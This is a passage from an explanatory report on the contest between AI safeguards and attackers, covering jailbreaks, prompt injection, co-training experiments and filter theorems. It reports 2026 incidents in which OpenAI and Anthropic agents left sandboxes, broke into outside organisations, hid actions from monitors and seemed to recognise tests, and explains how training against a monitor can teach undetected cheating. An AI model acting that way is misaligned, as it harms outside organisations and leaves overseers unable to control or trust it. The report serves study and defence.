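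Researchers could separate these possibilities with a time-shift test on models and jailbreaks from many dates. OpenAI already does part of this when it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the gap and tests again. But developers withdraw old models, and publishing working jailbreaks would help attackers, so no outsider seems to have the full set. AISI has published only a handful of measurements over about two years, on different subjects and with changing methods. Even the 12-year spam record did not settle the question of fluctuation.

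Developers are already at a disadvantage with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters, and the developer cannot patch copies on other people's computers. In October 2026, AISI reported some success with leaving dangerous material out of the training data for protein models. This did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training by users may undo the protection.

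AISI therefore regards safeguards on the leading closed models as a way to delay malicious users from getting a capability cheaply while defenders prepare for it. In 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. With a gap that short, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would hold back a given level of hacking skill for about half a year.

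### Can anyone fully solve prompt injection?

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. For example, a person might ask an agent to summarise her email, and one message might contain a line telling the agent to forward the others to a stranger. Here the user is the victim, and she may never see the attack.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote about the agent in its web browser that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, warned that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, an older attack.

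In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a surname, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that it never treats the surname as a command. The Centre argued that a language model has no such separation. It receives its instructions and the email it is reading as one stream of text, and uses all of it to predict what to write next. Developers can train a model to give some parts less weight, but this only makes a mistake less likely. The Centre therefore advised limiting the damage by restricting what the system can do, and avoiding language models altogether where the remaining risk is still too high.

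The two statements agree on the outcome, but for different reasons. OpenAI's comparison with scams implies that the problem will last as long as deception does. The Centre's reason concerns how current models work, so a model that kept instructions and data strictly apart could in principle avoid the problem. The Centre has nothing to sell, while OpenAI gains if customers see the remaining attacks as unavoidable. But OpenAI also has an interest in not alarming customers, which makes its admission more credible.

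"Never fully solved" could describe a safeguard that fails against one attack in three or one in a million, so measured success rates are more useful. They are mostly discouraging. In a 2025 public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan AI and AISI, entrants tried to make 22 agents break their rules, either directly or by planting instructions in material the agents read. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts worked, or about one in 30. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

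More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. In AISI's comparison, models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attacks from the competition ($R^2=0.097$).

Companies have reported progress since then. Anthropic said in August 2025 that its safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent, and in November that attacks on a newer model succeeded about 1 per cent of the time on a different, harder test. Anthropic did not regard 1 per cent as safe. If an attacker plants instructions on a page that a million agents visit, a 1 per cent success rate still means 10,000 successful attacks.

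Prompt injection probably has most in common with spam. In both, a stranger supplies the text, the defender has to tell hostile messages from ordinary ones, and nobody can define the difference exactly. That suggests a chase in which attackers reword their instructions and developers retrain their models. But there are only about two years of comparable figures, and companies keep changing the test as well as the model, so it isn't yet clear whether attackers are falling behind or just have to try more often.

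### Escapes and pauses in 2026

The contest between the limits AI developers set and their own models became public in the summer of 2026. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the test's answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

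OpenAI paused some of its training. In late August it called the break-in a "warning shot" and promised better-isolated sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control over its models and closer monitoring. Training then resumed, but on 20 September an agent escaped from a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July were insufficient.

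The second pause covered OpenAI's most capable models. The company announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of their sandboxes. They found previously unknown software flaws, and some of the agents reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route that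 agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This leaves open the possibility of routes that are hard to exploit.

Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

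Anthropic went through a similar sequence. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that on 30 July the company announced that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, which it had discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. It later paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported the halt in early September. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, point out that Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety rules.

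On 30 November Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next main model by six weeks, to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its safety work fell short, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved more than 100 people to safety and security work. The company also now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development.

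### Are the limits keeping up?

Developers seem to be getting quicker at noticing escapes. In July the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and Hugging Face detected them before OpenAI had named its models as the cause. In September OpenAI noticed the escape within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. This account of the timing comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, and no court has tested it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the automatic stop failed.

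The number of incidents is a poor guide to the trend. According to the suit, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, when it had made 27 cases public. Companies found many of their cases only after they began searching old records, so a rising count may reflect more searching. Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models between August and September, and AISI admitted that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations.

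Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. OpenAI has opened its internal systems to four research groups, according to the Russian news page that carried *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*. But one group, Apollo Research, can examine only the models and periods of training that OpenAI approved in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material.

Meanwhile, the models that sandboxes have to contain are improving. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in and whose design had passed a security review. Both models broke into it. The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking, so the test measured the models' capabilities, not how well the safeguards work. The result is still relevant to sandboxes, because they are also networks that people have designed and reviewed.

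OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did not keep closely enough to what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November. In OpenAI's tests, the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures, but in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi infers that the similar scores may hide a decline, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

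This resembles an arms race, with stronger containment on one side and more capable models on the other. But most of the evidence is of developers responding to models. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly strengthened their limits because of the escapes. The models became more capable mainly because developers trained them to do harder work, and developers would have done that without any sandbox. Models would also be adapting to the safeguards if training rewarded an agent for results it got by slipping past a restriction, since each round of training would then favour whatever behaviour the current restrictions failed to stop. Laboratory experiments can test this, and the next section describes some that train attackers and defenders against each other.

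Unlike hosts facing parasites, developers can also stop the other side from changing while they repair their defences. OpenAI did so for 11 days in September. The public record began only in July, and in it OpenAI has completed the full sequence of incident, pause, repair and resumption only twice, so it is impossible to judge from that record whether such pauses let containment catch up. Part of the pond study's result is disputed even though the study drew on three decades of sediment.

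## What happens when attackers and defenders are trained against each other?

Researchers who train an attacker and a defender against each other can hold one side fixed and rerun the contest, which nobody can do with the recent history of jailbreaks and escapes. They keep a copy of every version, stop training either side when they like, and restart from a different point. In most of these experiments, both sides improve at first. Later results depend heavily on which opponents each side faces.

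### Training as a game

Training an image program on attacked pictures, the one early defence that held up, is known as *adversarial training*. It is a game in which the attacker makes the best move available against the current program, and the trainer then adjusts the program in reply. The trainer is looking for the settings $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

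where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's alteration (no larger than $\varepsilon$) and $L$ the program's error. The inner part is the attacker's best move, and the outer part is the best reply, averaged over all pictures. In practice the two sides take turns, and this can go wrong.

Suppose a program has to tell cats from dogs. Shape gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the attacker can't alter it. A faint texture gives the right answer every time, measuring +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but the attacker can shift it by up to 2. A program that relies on the texture is always right until the attacker shifts every cat to −1 and every dog to +1, and then it is always wrong. Retrained on the altered pictures, it learns that −1 means cat. The attacker then stops altering the pictures, which makes the program always wrong again, and retraining returns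 it to its original rule.

This game has a Nash equilibrium in which the attacker shifts every texture to 0 and the program relies on shape, which makes it right 90 per cent of the time. Training the two in turns never reaches this equilibrium, because after each move the texture looks like a perfect clue. If the trainer instead mixed altered and unaltered pictures in equal parts, the texture would be useless and the program would rely on shape.

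Theorists have studied this kind of failure in simple models, as in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022). *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) summarises the results as showing that an equilibrium that resists attack exists, but alternating training may fail to reach it, mainly because the trainer fits features that an attacker can change.

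Smaller, smoother adjustments don't necessarily stop the circling. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players in zero-sum games who gradually favour whatever has worked so far, with a penalty that stops them from jumping to a single move. From almost any starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often, circling as it does in matching pennies. This holds even if the two sides use different penalties, and also in networks of more than two players.

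*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the result to a large class of more complicated games. It also notes that the path can drift slowly outwards even in simple games, as it did in the two-type model with separate generations, and cites modified training methods that converge, mostly in the simple games.

### How can anyone tell progress from change?

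When attackers and defenders are both learning, their scores against each other are a poor measure of either side's skill. A steady score can mean that both are improving equally, as happens with hosts and parasites, but also that they are cycling through the same strategies or drifting at random. A defender's score can rise because the attacker has got worse. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller described this problem in 1995 for simulated evolution, where programmers had been plotting such scores as if they measured skill.

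As a remedy, they saved the best individual of every generation and, after the run, tested each one against its opponents' ancestors. This is a time-shift test that needs no frozen samples. The table shows three histories in which every champion beats the one before it, so the latest result looks the same in all three.

| The champion of round 7 plays the champion of round | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
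|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| Rock, paper, scissors | win | loss | draw | win | loss | draw |
| Champions suited only to recent opponents | win | win | even | even | even | even |

A competitor that beats all of its ancestors may still lose to opponents it has never met. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish *local* progress, against current opponents, from *historical* progress, against old ones, and *global* progress, against new ones not used in training. They write that earlier experiments had shown no long-term global progress, and that the most common outcome was a cycle in which similar strategies disappeared and returned repeatedly. Selecting for historical progress can even produce weaker competitors. In one comparison, champions bred against a "hall of fame" of past winners improved more reliably but lost to some champions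 bred without it.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested directly for global progress using Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs compete inside a simulated computer. The computer has a circular memory of 8,000 cells and runs one instruction from each program in turn. It doesn't distinguish between instructions and data, so programs can overwrite each other and themselves. A program that crashes is out, and the last one running wins.

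The method is a simple loop:

1. Start with one program.
2. Use a language model to write variations, and let each of them compete in a single battle against all the earlier champions.
3. Make the best one the next champion, leave the earlier champions as they are, and go back to step 2.

The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI. Larger models did not do noticeably better in early trials. Within each round, Kumar and colleagues sorted the candidates into a grid by how many processes they started and how much memory they touched, and kept the best in each square. Candidates competed only with others that behaved similarly, so a weak but unusual program could survive long enough to lead to a strong one. When they replaced the grid with a single square, performance fell, especially in the later rounds.

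In a battle of $N$ programs lasting $T$ steps, program $i$ scores

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac NT\cdot\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if the program is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it is not. The survivors share the points at each step, so it pays both to last and to eliminate others. If one of two programs crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and its rival 1.5.

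For comparison, Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 programs written by people. Without any evolution, one program from the language model beat 1.7 per cent of them on average. After evolution, at least one evolved program won or drew against 96 per cent of the human programs. But a typical evolved program won or drew against only 28 per cent, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

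They then ran the full loop from 96 different human-written starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human programs. Champions from later rounds beat or drew with a larger share of these programs, and one of the better champions beat 80 per cent of them. Nobody had bred the champions to beat these programs, so the result is evidence of global progress, at least against opponents that do not adapt.

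Kumar and colleagues also recorded how each champion scored against every human program. These profiles grew more similar across the 96 runs, but the code did not. The researchers compare this emergence of similar behaviour from different programs to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

Kumar and colleagues are rightly cautious about this convergence between runs. It was weak, did not appear in every run, and showed up only when they pooled many runs. Their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed less and less within each run, but the design partly guarantees this because opponents accumulate, so each new one changes the opposition less than the one before. The researchers did not expect the convergence between runs, but some of it could still come from success alone, since programs that beat nearly everyone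 have similar records however they do it.

### What remembering old opponents does

Kumar and colleagues also ran versions in which a new program had to beat only the last champion, or the last three. They counted cycles, which are sets of three champions where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Programs that faced ten past opponents produced 77 per cent fewer cycles than programs that faced one.

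Training with a memory of earlier opponents can slow a cycle without stopping it, as in rock, paper, scissors. If each new player only has to beat the last one, the sequence is rock, paper, scissors, rock and so on. If each has to do as well as possible against all the earlier players together, and switches when two moves are equally good, the sequence becomes rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock. The cycle continues because every move still loses to another. Memory removes a cycle only if a single player can combine the strengths of several. A Core War program can do this to some extent, and one evolved champion merged two strategies that human players normally use separately. This ability is probably why so many of the cycles vanished, though the ones that remained suggest that combining has limits.

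The method's name suggests more coevolution than the experiment contains. Only the newest program changes, and the old champions cannot adapt to it. Successive programs kept improving against a fixed set of outside opponents, rather than holding a steady score. The process is closer to a defender keeping a record of every past attack than to a host and parasite evolving together.

### Stopping one side

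Hill (2025) trained an attacker and four defenders at once in *Co-Evolving Complexity*. The defenders protect one end of a board while the attacker designs the units that advance on them, and stronger units cost the attacker more. After 500 games both sides had learned tactics that nobody had programmed. The attacker sent units down both edges of the board at once in 94 per cent of games, and the defenders spread out to meet such threats in 93 per cent. Games lasted 83 steps on average, compared with 19 when both sides moved at random.

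When Hill trained each side against an opponent that moved at random and never learned, the tactics hardly developed. Defenders spread out in only 13 per cent of games, and the attacker used both edges in 14 per cent. The defenders still survived for 216 steps, far longer than those that had learned to cooperate, because their opponent was so poor, so survival time was a misleading measure of skill.

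Hill also describes survival time rising unevenly, with dips when the attacker found a new tactic, and interprets this as an endless cycle rather than an equilibrium. The evidence for that is thin because the published curve illustrates the pattern rather than plotting data from any one run, the training was short, and Hill did not test late players against early ones. The comparison also involves opponents that never learned anything, rather than a capable opponent that stopped learning.

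In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version with language models. The defender is a small AI agent trained to resist prompt injection. In each round, an automated search looks for planted instructions that still work on the current defender, which then trains on them. The defender is rewarded for both finishing the user's task and resisting the attack, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

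When Yang and colleagues let both sides adapt, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 29 to 3 per cent over ten rounds. When they froze the defender, the share rose from 27 to 66 per cent. This fits the Red Queen hypothesis, which predicts that a defender that stops adapting becomes more vulnerable.

When the attacker was frozen during training, its success rate against the defender fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent within three rounds and eventually to zero. But in the final test, attacks succeeded against this defender 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for the defender trained with a changing attacker.

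### How much safer do language models become?

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division trained groups of four attackers and four defenders (*Peer Pressure*, 2026). In the main experiment, attackers hid known kinds of flaw in changes to a program, and defenders reviewed the changes. Attackers were rewarded only if the changed program built, passed its tests and could be exploited in a sandbox, so a change that merely looked suspicious earned nothing. Every 50 rounds, the researchers replaced the weakest model in a group with a variant or blend of stronger ones. A single attacker-defender pair tends to settle on one strategy, after which both stop learning.

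They applied the same method to jailbreaks, using a model that screens requests as the defender. The table gives the results from both studies. Review accuracy is the average of the share of flawed changes caught and the share of sound changes passed, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Test | Before training, or with no defence | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: planted instructions that succeed | 36.4% | 4.2% |
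| The same test: user's task completed safely under attack | 43.2% | 83.1% |
| Pahwa and colleagues: jailbreaks that succeed | 36.0% (no screening model) | 4.6% |
| Jailbreaks for harmful behaviours kept out of training | 41.5% | 7.2% |
| Code review accuracy on the program used in training | 61.4% | 87.0% |
| Code review accuracy on four other programs | 55.9% | 64.8% |

The code reviewer improved by nearly 26 points on the program it trained with, but by only 9 on other programs. Training against a frozen attacker brought it to only 60.8 per cent on those other programs, little better than the 59.3 per cent it had reached through ordinary training on security examples.

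Yang and colleagues tested their defender against two sets of attacks that it had not encountered before and that adapt to the defence they face. These succeeded 8.1 and 12.4 per cent of the time, two to three times the rate in the main test. The best rival defence they tested let through 18.9 and 17.5 per cent. On a second base model, however, three rivals let through fewer attacks than their defender in the main test, but all three also reduced the number of tasks completed.

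In the main jailbreak test of Pahwa and colleagues, most of the fall in successful attacks came from having a screening model at all. One with only ordinary safety training let through 9.2 per cent of attacks, and training against attackers cut that to 4.6 per cent. The test uses 1,725 items fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how the screening model would fare against someone who kept trying. On a test designed to catch wrongful refusals, adding the screening model raised the refusal rate for safe requests from 2.1 to 3.8 per cent.

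Their code experiment also amounts to a time-shift test. The attackers' success at going unnoticed by the first defenders rose from 19 to 37 per cent, and the defenders' accuracy against the first attackers rose from 62 to 89 per cent. When current versions faced each other, the attackers went unnoticed about 14 per cent of the time throughout, with no significant trend. Both sides improved while the score between them stayed level. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the defender pulled ahead. One possible reason is that their attacker was a search guided by an unchanging model, while Pahwa and colleagues trained both sides.

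Defences can also adapt without any training. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the models start afresh each round, and only their repairs and filter rules carry over. One team attacked a pharmacy management program with ten known flaws and the other repaired it. The repairs held against 80 per cent of the flaws by the third round and 90 per cent by the fifth, while the attackers went from five successful exploits to seven. A control group of cooperating agents broke the service while trying to fix flaws in up to 60 per cent of cases, which didn't happen when the repairers worked from an attacker's precise reports. The same approach blocked only 45 per cent of jailbreaks, with almost no false alarms. Huang and colleagues also claim that their defences work against unseen attacks.

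### What a closed game leaves out

These experiments can establish causes that the records of spam and malware could only suggest. By freezing one side or shortening its memory, a researcher can show that a changing opponent produces a better defender or that training against old opponents suppresses cycles. The experiments can also expose weaknesses, since a defence that fails against a simulated attacker will probably fail against a real one. Surviving a simulated attack is much weaker evidence that a defence is secure, because the experimenter decided what the attacker could do.

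Pahwa and colleagues fixed the kinds of flaw before training began. Their attackers learned to hide known flaws better but could not invent new kinds, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if attackers could. Core War is also restricted, with the same instructions and the same memory in every game. Real attackers can work outside such limits, as the thieves did when they could not break a cipher and stole a signing key instead.

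Success is also easier to measure in a closed game. A program in Core War is either running or not, but a separate model has to judge whether a jailbreak has produced something harmful. Pahwa and colleagues acknowledge that the judge in their training has blind spots, which the defender inherits. The defender in training also learns from every successful attack, whereas a company never hears about some of the successful attacks on its products.

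A defender also looks better in a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound changes than it would if flaws were rare. Pahwa and colleagues used such a test. On the program used in training, their reviewer catches 84 per cent of flaws and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound changes. If only 5 in 100 real changes were flawed, fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct. If 1 in 100 were, about 8 per cent would be correct, and a programmer might well stop reading them.

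Finally, most of these games have one population on each side, or a single line of descent. In *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, Raj and Deb (2026) propose evolving jailbreaks and defences against each other by a method developed for war games. Every attacker meets every defender, and the two sides take turns evolving. With 100 on each side, each generation requires 10,000 matches, which takes little compute in a war game but a lot when each match requires a language model. On the open web, thousands of attackers would adapt independently and on different schedules. Raj and Deb report no experiments of their own, and they say it is not yet known whether taking turns would still keep such a contest stable.

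## Can AI systems and their safeguards reach a stable equilibrium?

Nobody can run the contest over real AI systems to its end in a laboratory, so predictions of its outcome rely mostly on arguments about what each side can do. The outcome may also differ between contests. For example, developers might find a lasting fix for prompt injection while people keep jailbreaking chatbots.

### Reasons to expect no end

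How well an AI system resists attack depends on how easily an attacker can find an input that works. A large number of possible inputs does not by itself favour attackers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about $10^{470}$ possible messages of 100 words, and developers can test only a tiny fraction of them. But a 128-bit key has about $10^{38}$ possible values, and there the large number protects the defender. In the prompt injection competition of 2025, about one attempt in 30 succeeded.

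Each more capable model may also reopen the contest. A jailbreak that got a vague recipe out of one model may get a usable one out of its successor. The best counterargument is that developers have the new model first, so they can use it to search for jailbreaks and screen requests before outsiders get access. This argument is weaker for sandbox escapes, because the new model is what developers are trying to contain.

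Training an agent against a detector can make the detector useless. Suppose an agent cheats on 20 of 1,000 training tasks and a monitor catches 18 of those cases. The developer penalises the 18, and the agent stops cheating in that way. The other two earn a reward, so training makes that kind of cheating more common. After enough rounds, the agent may cheat as often as before while the monitor catches none of it, much as phages leave behind the bacteria they cannot infect. A developer can avoid some of this by keeping a second monitor out of training and using it only to check the result. But if the developer adjusts training whenever the second monitor raises an alarm, that monitor gradually becomes part of training too.

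Finally, nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that defenders' better models might not make up for this, because even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. However, a downloaded model improves only if somebody trains it further, so defenders know roughly what they face and can prepare. Preparation works well against software flaws, which a patch removes, and less well against toxins.

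These arguments count against a standstill or a settled win. They are all compatible with a steady score.

### What a cheap filter cannot do

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some models defeat every filter that uses little compute. Such a filter reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to the model. Its designer can try prompts on the model but cannot see the model's internals.

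The main theorem applies to any program $G$ that writes highly varied innocent prompts. It states that there exist a model $M'$ and an attacker's program $G'$, about as fast as $G$, such that $G'$ can get harmful output from $M'$, but no filter much faster than $M'$ can tell the prompts of $G'$ from those of $G$. If such a filter passes 99 per cent of the innocent prompts, it must also pass about 99 per cent of the harmful ones.

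The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes a fixed amount of computing time that using more machines can't shorten. Cryptographers have built candidates from the same kind of arithmetic as RSA and, more recently, from a version of learning with errors.

Two further results cover stronger filters. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no filter with a feasible amount of computing can detect the harmful prompts, and the proof needs a weaker assumption. For filters that check answers, every model $M$ has a counterpart, about as fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the answers of $M$, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In this second result, nobody can work out the harm in advance, as with a business plan whose consequences appear only when a firm carries it out.

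The theorem is an existence result, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. The theorem rules out a method of building fast filters that works on every model, but it doesn't show that any filter now in use fails on the model it guards. In the same way, the existence of breakable ciphers doesn't show that AES is breakable. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses often become real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of over \$60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The assumption that filters run faster than the model is realistic, since Anthropic's improved classifiers add only about 1 per cent to the computing. It is an open question whether ordinary training ever produces a model that understands requests its filter cannot read.

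One way around the main theorem is to use a guard as capable as the model. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a "Scientist AI", which explains the world without pursuing goals of its own, could watch over AI agents. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system if a trustworthy one of equal ability existed. A fair answer is that judging a plan is a different job from carrying it out, and Bengio's group wants the guard only to judge. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, and their theorems do not rule out trained refusals or monitors that read a model's internal state.

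### A game of attack and defence

*Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025) models the contest between a population of defenders and a population of attackers. Each defender chooses whether to pay for protection, each attacker chooses whether to attack, and the choice with the higher current payoff spreads within each population. The table gives the defender's payoff first and leaves out fines.

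| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | $0,\ 0$ | $-w,\ b_a-c_a$ |
| Defence | $b_d-c_d,\ 0$ | $vb_d-(1-v)w-c_d,\ (1-v)b_a-c_a$ |

Here $w$ is what the defender loses in a break-in, $b_d$ the benefit of avoiding one, and $c_d$ the cost of defending. An attack costs $c_a$ and brings $b_a$ if it succeeds. The defence works with probability $v$. The game has five equilibria, one for each cell of the table and one in which both populations are mixed.

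| Equilibrium | Stable when |
|---|---|
| Nobody defends, nobody attacks | $c_d>b_d$ and $c_a>b_a$ |
| Nobody defends, everybody attacks | $c_a<b_a$ and $c_d>v(b_d+w)$ |
| Everybody defends, nobody attacks | $c_d<b_d$ and $c_a>(1-v)b_a$ |
| Everybody defends, everybody attacks | $c_a<(1-v)b_a$ and $c_d<v(b_d+w)$ |
| Both populations mixed | In none of the games examined |

(The preprint's text prints $1+v$ in the third condition, but its payoffs give $1-v$.)

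Bashir and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of costs and benefits. The state in which everybody defends and everybody attacks was stable in 39.8 per cent of them, more than any other state. In that state, defences stop a fraction $v$ of attacks and the rest keep succeeding indefinitely. When they added an expected fine of 0.1 for attackers, on a scale where the defender's loss is at most 1, the most common stable state became the one in which everybody defends and nobody attacks. The journal version, *Co-evolutionary dynamics of attack and defence in cybersecurity* (2026), also reports that raising $v$ from 0.2 to 0.8 nearly halves the frequency of successful attacks.

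The 39.8 per cent figure applies to the random numbers, not to any actual network. The first state never occurred because the sampling rules required both benefits to exceed their costs, so its absence is not a finding.

Whether the game can cycle also depends on the payoffs. In the first table, a firm that meets no attacker gets $b_d$, the benefit of avoiding a break-in, if it is defended and nothing if it is not. The second entry is doubtful, because neither firm has suffered a break-in. Suppose instead that both get the benefit, and let $w=1$, $b_d=0.6$, $c_d=0.32$, $v=0.8$, $b_a=0.5$ and $c_a=0.2$. Defending is then worthwhile only while more than a quarter of attackers are active, and attacking is worthwhile only while fewer than three quarters of firms defend. When attacks become rare, firms cut security spending, the attackers return, and the firms start spending again. This Red Queen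 cycle continues forever, and on average one firm in ten suffers a break-in. With the original table, the same parameter values lead to every firm being defended and no attacks.

A larger gap is that the game holds $v$ fixed, although a contest over safeguards is largely about whether attackers can push $v$ down and developers can push it back up. The game is more useful for showing what happens when money runs short. *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) considers uneven access to advanced AI defences and finds that when strong protection is expensive, defenders move towards weak protection and attacks succeed.

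### Does more investment favour the defence?

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides spend more. In their model of software flaws, a program has $N$ flaws, the attacker searches with effort $A$ and the defender with effort $D$, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. The expected number of flaws that the attacker knows and the defender does not is

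$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\min(A,N)\cdot\frac{N-\min(D,N)}{N}$$

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker does best when both have found half of them.

| Effort on each side | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws only the attacker knows | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, which helps the attacker, but later the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the same pattern appears wherever fully covering a point stops attacks there, the defender can eventually cover every point, the attacker can find gaps until then, and the damage depends on whether anything gets through a gap.

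A 2019 paper noted that automated search might lead attackers and defenders to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender.

Missile defence is their exception. If every incoming missile faces two interceptors that each hit half the time, a quarter of the missiles get through. Ten missiles produce 2.5 expected hits and 1,000 produce 250, so greater spending on both sides helps the attacker. The defender can't fill the sky with interceptors because they would get in each other's way.

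Whether AI safeguards can win by investment depends on which of these cases they resemble. Software flaws look like the first, provided defenders find them faster than programmers add new ones. Jailbreak attempts look more like missiles, because each has some chance of passing the filter and developers can never finish listing the bad prompts. Unlike intercepting a missile, blocking a prompt teaches the developer something about similar prompts, so the comparison is too pessimistic if those lessons generalise well.

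The model has one round and adds no new flaws during it. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would not change the pattern but had not explored this in depth. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the result matters only if companies invest in defence. A hospital that never installs patches stays at the left of the table however much software makers spend. Biology may differ again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that tools built for defence can shift the balance unpredictably. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions how useful it is to ask which side is ahead, because the aim either way is to push the balance further towards defence.

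### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can also stop trying to recognise attacks and restrict what a successful one could achieve. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2025 with CaMeL, a design for AI agents that use tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
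2. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material and returns particular facts from it.
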